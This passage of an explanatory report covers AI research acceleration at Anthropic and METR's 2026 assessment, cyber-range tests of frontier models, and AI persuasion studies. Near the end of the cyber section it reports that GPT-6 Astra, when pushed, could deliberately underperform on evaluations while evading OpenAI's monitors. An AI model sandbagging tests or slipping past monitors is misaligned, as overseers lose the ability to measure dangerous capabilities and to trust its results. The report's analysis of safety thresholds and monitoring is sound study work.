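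Companies can also buy more chips as better AI brings in more money. This takes longer than changing software and can meet political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a research note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team reviewed the possible bottlenecks, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to an explosion that never stops than to a limited speed-up, which could still ruin a plan. A laboratory that works three times as fast for two years makes six years of progress at the old rate. Legislators who had counted on four years before a given advance would have only sixteen months.

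### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 pilot survey about a speed-up of this size. METR ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute and questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning a two-year period in which "effective compute" grew by at least as large a factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better software as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its software needs only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. An imaginary panel of experts would compare two models' economic value to decide whether they performed equally well.

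The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap between the groups would close. Supposing that AI had beaten people at METR's day-long research problems would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

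The two groups differed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event a probability below 0.5%, while the median expert gave each a probability above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

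Most of the experts thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI. If they were right, waiting to measure such an acceleration would give little or no earlier warning than waiting for AGI. Tests of month-long research projects would be more useful, because AI could pass them before the acceleration began.

The survey's eighteen respondents are too few to support firm conclusions, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A few also seem to have understood the definitions differently. The survey predates METR's 2026 findings of faster progress at Anthropic.

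### The earliest warnings

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to measure research automation and its effects, but warn that many of them would reveal automation only after it had happened. For example, the number of human researchers might even rise until just before full automation, because people become more valuable while they do the parts that AI can't. Four of the other measures seem likely to give the earliest warning.

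Before anyone relies on AI for research, tests on research tasks can show what it could do. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so Chan and colleagues want more tests of other skills, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. The pilot survey suggests these tests should include projects lasting a month or more.

Experiments that compare teams of people, teams of AI agents and mixed teams most closely match Cotra's definitions. AI has reached adequacy if the AI team makes any progress on the whole research process, parity if it does better than the people working without AI, and supremacy if it does better than the mixed team. These experiments are expensive, and their results depend on which tasks and people the organisers choose. However, adding an AI team costs little where someone has already measured human performance.

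A company's list of what AI may do without human approval could also give early warning. The list might cover changing important code or starting a training run. A company that follows its own rules has to change the list before it hands over the work. But staff might make exceptions or approve requests without reading them, so an unchanged list would not be very reassuring.

The last of the four is the share of computing power that a company uses to run AI for its own research. This measures actual use, so it reacts later than a good test, but companies already track it for planning. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a chart from OpenAI posted by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.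 Willison guessed that a jump in late July came from staff getting access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Wasteful use can also raise spending, so neither figure shows how much faster the research went.

All four measures could understate the importance of the last human task. Suppose AI does everything except set the direction of research, and people can do that only slowly. Progress might barely accelerate even though automation was almost complete by these measures. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI then learned to set the direction too, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed.

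Most of the data is private, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies use their computing power, and that independent groups make estimates from public sources in the meantime.

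## How an AI research threshold was met at Anthropic in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety framework. This is the best available test of whether a risk-linked milestone can trigger changes in safety strategy, because Anthropic had defined the threshold and planned its response in advance, and METR had just spent eleven weeks examining the company's private data.

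### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI gave such help.
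- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, chips or general productivity, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

If more chips and better algorithms each normally triple effective compute in a year, together they increase it ninefold. Two years of progress in a single year would increase it 81-fold.

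Expecting an acceleration is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic can act before one shows up in its results. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met, and much of the evidence is private.

By July, meeting the threshold had milder consequences than it would have had under Anthropic's original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published the same day, predicted that the move away from hard commitments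 would upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold triggers a list of safety projects and reports, and a delay only in special circumstances.

### Two risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as negative.

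METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, Anthropic met its threshold through such an acceleration. METR had recommended that the company report more leading indicators, which change before the finished models do.

Early in 2026, *wunan's shortform* quoted a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that models scored almost too well for the tests to show further improvement. According to the complaint, Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out an imminent acceleration.

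Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but did not believe the pace had doubled yet.

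The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

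In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

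The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement uncertainty, but it could affect what Anthropic had to do. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers models past the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, but its review came out 83 days after the report.

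### METR's eleven weeks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

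METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could refuse requests for information and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described in the previous section.

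| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's models on the index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the third row comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

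Including unreleased models changed the result. METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once the recent internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. Outsiders relying on releases would therefore have been slower to recognise the acceleration.

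METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

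The 80% estimate affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold by October. If progress is running at twice the old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The policy requires twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or 2.4 times the old pace in this example. On a strict reading of the policy, METR's central figures fall short of the required doubling, though the gap is well within the margin of error. Cotra read the policy less strictly and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

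Readers can't check METR's conclusions properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

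Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing methods for faster research could bring the danger closer. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

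The first separates software from chips, each of which multiplies effective compute by three in a normal year in the policy's example. For effective compute to grow 81-fold in a year while chips still contribute only threefold, software has to contribute 27-fold, or three years' worth of software progress in one. If software had contributed two-thirds of earlier progress rather than half, it would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

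In her second step, she separated researchers' labour from the chips they use for experiments. She assumed that the two matter about equally and that the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If the supply of chips grows as before, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour, and doubling it four times.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thought that after several months of this the speed-up might have reached about ten times, though she called the figure very uncertain.

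The first two steps can be written as

speed-up of researchers = (1 + (A − 1) / s)^(1/w)

A is the new pace of overall progress compared with the old one, s is the share of earlier progress that came from software, and w is the weight of labour in research. With A = 2 and both s and w at one half, the answer is nine. It is sensitive to every assumption:

| Change from the basic case | Speed-up of researchers |
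|---|---|
| None | 9 times |
| Software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 6.3 times |
| AI caused only 80% of the extra progress | 6.8 times |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, as in the all-developer figure | 3.2 times |
| Progress is 3 times as fast | 25 times |
| Researchers have twice the experimental chips expected on the old trend | 4.5 times |
| Labour has a weight of 70% | 4.8 times |
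| Labour has a weight of 30% | 39 times |

An acceleration caused mainly by AI is also some evidence against the more pessimistic estimates of how well thinking can substitute for computing power, unless AI is helping mostly by choosing better experiments.

Staff reports seem to support Cotra's figure. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The employees voted with emoji, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

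Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate the speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if coding is half of a researcher's work, faster coding alone can at most double useful output. A larger increase in code output would mean either that AI was also helping with the rest of the work or that staff were writing code of little value. Kwa noted that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

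Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted the details. The naive extrapolation also conflicts with Cotra's last step. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help has to grow quickly just to keep progress at double the old pace, and even faster for the feedback loop to take off.

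### What Anthropic told investors

In documents for its planned stock market flotation, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of these documents. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that it had been late to identify one before, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models.

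The day before, Anthropic had published safety information for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. This is compatible with the next day's statement, which was about where the company expected its research to go rather than about a single model. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

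On 15 July, METR thought the early warning threshold might already have been crossed. Zinner treats that threshold as the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which fits the dispute over 1.97. But the July judgement was about models that already existed, while the 10 November judgement was about models still to come, so the time between them is not a sound measure of the detection lag.

If the July models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the lag was 113 days, ending when METR published its review on 5 November. Most of the researchers suspected that the models had not crossed it, in which case there was no crossing to detect. For the judgement about future models, the public lag was at most eight days, because Anthropic was still saying on 2 November that it had not yet met the threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it should have reached that judgement sooner.

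### What the threshold required

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, its policy commits it to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
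- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together;
- publish its progress in risk reports, with review by at least one independent outside party.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers should make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause one. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone.

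The policy requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained, though it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This requirement will rarely apply, because companies keep their strongest models private and clear evidence about them is hard to get.

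Some of the work had started long before November. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had launched the moonshot projects. In its first published response after the threshold was met, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. Under its ordinary schedule, the next risk report was due between mid-November and mid-February.

Anthropic had also told investors on 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research") that the company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according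 to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its flotation").

### Amodei's proposal to wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require more than his company's policy does. In July he signed an open letter on preparing for a slowdown, and in September he called for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

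The proposed wait addresses the same danger as Anthropic's threshold, but it would apply to each much stronger model, whether or not anyone had measured a doubling. It would also bind competitors, which answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down by itself. He also interpreted its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

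METR's assessment took 85 days from the start of work to publication, so a similar investigation would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Evaluators who already worked inside a company could be quicker. Neither wait would be long enough to build defences against a determined state, because that might take a year or two. Either wait would be more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to use in research than for preparing a company that has neglected its security.

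### Early, on time or late

Anthropic's threshold gave an earlier warning than most definitions of AGI would have. The company met it while its newest model still seemed far from replacing its researchers, let alone people in every office job. The threshold also gave an earlier warning than many forecasters would have. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

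Whether the warning came in time depends on how long the response takes. Logging, monitoring and outside review can start within months, so the trigger was probably on time for these. It is less clear that it left enough time for strong security. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. If near-full automation is the point of no return, a one-year security programme that began on 10 November 2026 would finish with a few weeks to spare, and a two-year programme would finish more than ten months late. A two-year programme that began in April 2026, when Anthropic started its moonshot projects, would be only about three months late. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a year, but it suggests that the trigger came late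 for the slowest and most important measures.

Later thresholds may be harder to detect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities AI needs for research were also becoming harder to measure. One remedy, suggested by Anthropic's policy, is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder safeguards. If a threshold had been set at 1.5 times the old pace, the company's central estimate in August would have been enough to trigger a response almost three months before November's announcement, and there would have been no need to decide whether 1.97 counted as two.

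## Cyber offence and persuasion as separate milestones

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring the pace of AI research, and its estimate still had a wide margin of error. Cyber offence is easier to measure, because testers can find out in days whether a model can take over a practice network. Persuasion is harder to assess, because researchers can measure how far a chatbot moves someone's opinion, but nobody knows how large a shift would damage a society.

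### Two levels of cyber ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework under which the company rated its 2026 models, sets two levels for cyber offence. A model reaches the "high" level if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks from happening on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws. A model reaches the "critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

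- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

At the high level, OpenAI must have strong security while it develops the model and safeguards against misuse before release. At the critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

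Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a single level, for a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. This ties the threshold closely to the danger, but testers have to estimate how attackers would use the model as well as what it can do. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, though someone still has to decide what counts as "many" systems or a well-defended one.

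### From a weak network to a strong one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences. The full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in April 2026, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By counting steps, AISI could track progress before any model had completed the attack.

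The test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this to mean that the gains were not confined to one family of models.

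In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least that much better nearly one time in five. Its success on the second range is stronger evidence of improvement.

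AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI published the results on 1 December.

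| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
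| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50.

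The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Testing this way still makes sense, because a thief who copied a model's weights could remove the safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Both are better reasons for caution than the missing safeguards, especially the lack of defenders, since a real company might notice an intruder that has been at work for 15 hours.

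Zero Energy also gave no gradual warning. Models went from failing every time to succeeding every time in one generation, so the range can no longer distinguish between the best models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, suggests steadier progress. It reports success rates of 39% for GPT-6 Astra and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol on hard challenges involving real software and hardware. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. A set of tests with several levels of difficulty is more useful as a trigger, because it can show a model approaching the threshold.

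### What the results changed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it described the model as too powerful for general release and gave it only to selected partners. By November it had settled on releasing one underlying model in two forms, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This lets defenders use the model's full abilities without making everyone else wait, provided that the safeguards hold and Anthropic checks applicants well.

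OpenAI's response followed its framework more closely. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion its staff had reached the previous night. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

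Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitors are meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. These changes can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in.

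OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered the strongest features to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders later. It also had commercial reasons to get the model to defenders, because it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, Fortune (2026) reported.

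The framework's instruction to halt development never applied, because on paper OpenAI never lacked adequate safeguards for a model it had rated critical. Before 1 September, it thought only that Astra might be critical. That day, it announced both that the model was critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Acting on a preliminary finding was sensible, and it gave the company 25 days to work on safeguards before it confirmed the rating. But a company that decides when to confirm a rating can also avoid having to halt by waiting until its safeguards are ready.

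Future ratings may be less reliable, because a cyber test shows a model's full ability only if the model tries its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that when testers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. The conditions were artificial, and OpenAI also found Astra more respectful of security rules than its predecessor. Still, a model with that ability could make a dangerous threshold look further away than it is.

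### Seven months of warning

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the strong network from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after the first success on the weak one. The result became public on 1 December. OpenAI first rated one of its models high in February and first rated one critical in September, a similar interval.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI had already warned at the end of 2025 that future models could reach the high level. The success rate of OpenAI's models on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. Someone who treated that warning as a trigger would have had about a year before the Zero Energy results.

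Anyone who waited for independent confirmation lost much of this time. AISI published its findings 116 days after OpenAI announced that Astra might be critical. The detection lag was shorter, since OpenAI told the public in August, but a government that had decided to act only on AISI's findings would have waited the full 116 days.

A company that began work in early April, when Mythos Preview appeared, had five months before the release of GPT-6 Astra. That was long enough to install overdue security updates and tighten access to its systems, two of the basics that AISI recommended at the time. An organisation that needed two years to replace its old computers would still be at work in spring 2028. Even if it had started when OpenAI made its forecast at the end of 2025, it would not have finished before Astra's release.

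Attackers have not waited for the strongest models either. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using known weaknesses and freely available attack software, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. A hospital with unpatched computers is therefore in danger well before a model reaches OpenAI's critical level. A better milestone for the hospital would be the date on which cheap models could exploit ordinary security lapses, but no developer announces that date under its framework.

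Defenders are using AI too. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand security flaws in one month, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne expected AI to cause more incidents mainly because it quickly finds long-neglected flaws. A late response can be very expensive, but most victims can rebuild their systems afterwards. Cyber offence may therefore have no single point of no return, with the theft of a frontier model's weights as the clearest exception.

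### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in Britain to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in all. They compared participants' opinions with those of control groups and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

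Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, raising its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

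These results count against a threshold based on a developer's newest model. With special training, a small open model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A political group could do this training itself, and no test at a frontier company would detect it. The results also showed no sign of a sudden jump like the one on Zero Energy. Persuasiveness rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so a model trained with a hundred times as much would gain only about three points.

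Chatbots have shifted voters' attitudes towards candidates in experiments, though elections may be harder to influence than opinions on single issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about ten points.

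*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested a model on more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, money and health. The model could change beliefs and behaviour when researchers told it to manipulate, but the results varied with the subject and the country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well they worked. A company therefore can't assume that a result for one subject in one country holds elsewhere, or count manipulative sentences instead of measuring their effect.

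Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention. A campaign has to win people's attention first, often in competition with its opponents. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can change minds in a conversation, but much weaker evidence about its effect across a whole country.

### From changed minds to damaged debate

How many people use a persuasive model matters at least as much as its score in an experiment. Suppose a conversation with the model moves 4% of participants from one candidate to the other. If a tenth of voters take part, 0.4% of all voters switch, and the gap between the two candidates changes by 0.8 percentage points. If half of voters take part, the same model changes the gap by 4 points.

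Changing an election result is still different from damaging a society's ability to reason. In Kokotajlo's persuasion scenario, the danger is that public argument becomes too tribal for anyone to act on the risks from AI. This could happen without any change in average opinion. If one party's chatbot moves its supporters ten points one way and a rival's moves an equal number of people ten points the other way, the average stays the same but the two groups end up 20 points further apart. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so competition between persuasive chatbots could also damage public reasoning by leaving everyone worse informed.

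The same ability can also improve people's reasoning. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talk with a chatbot that argued against those theories. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A high persuasion score wouldn't show whether a chatbot reduces belief in conspiracy theories or spreads it.

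Researchers could instead track trust in reliable news, agreement about basic facts, or hostility between parties. These measures capture the harm more directly, but they change slowly and for many reasons, including television, social media and the economy. Even after a survey showed a clear change for the worse, researchers might need years to work out how much of it AI had caused. If people had become more tribal in the meantime, they might also dispute the survey.

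### Why two frameworks disagree

In the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached the "medium" level when it removed the persuasion category in April 2025. The headline of Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) emphasised that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation as a critical risk.

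OpenAI gave two reasons. It thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion did not fit its new criteria. To qualify for tracking, a danger must be:

- plausible;
- measurable;
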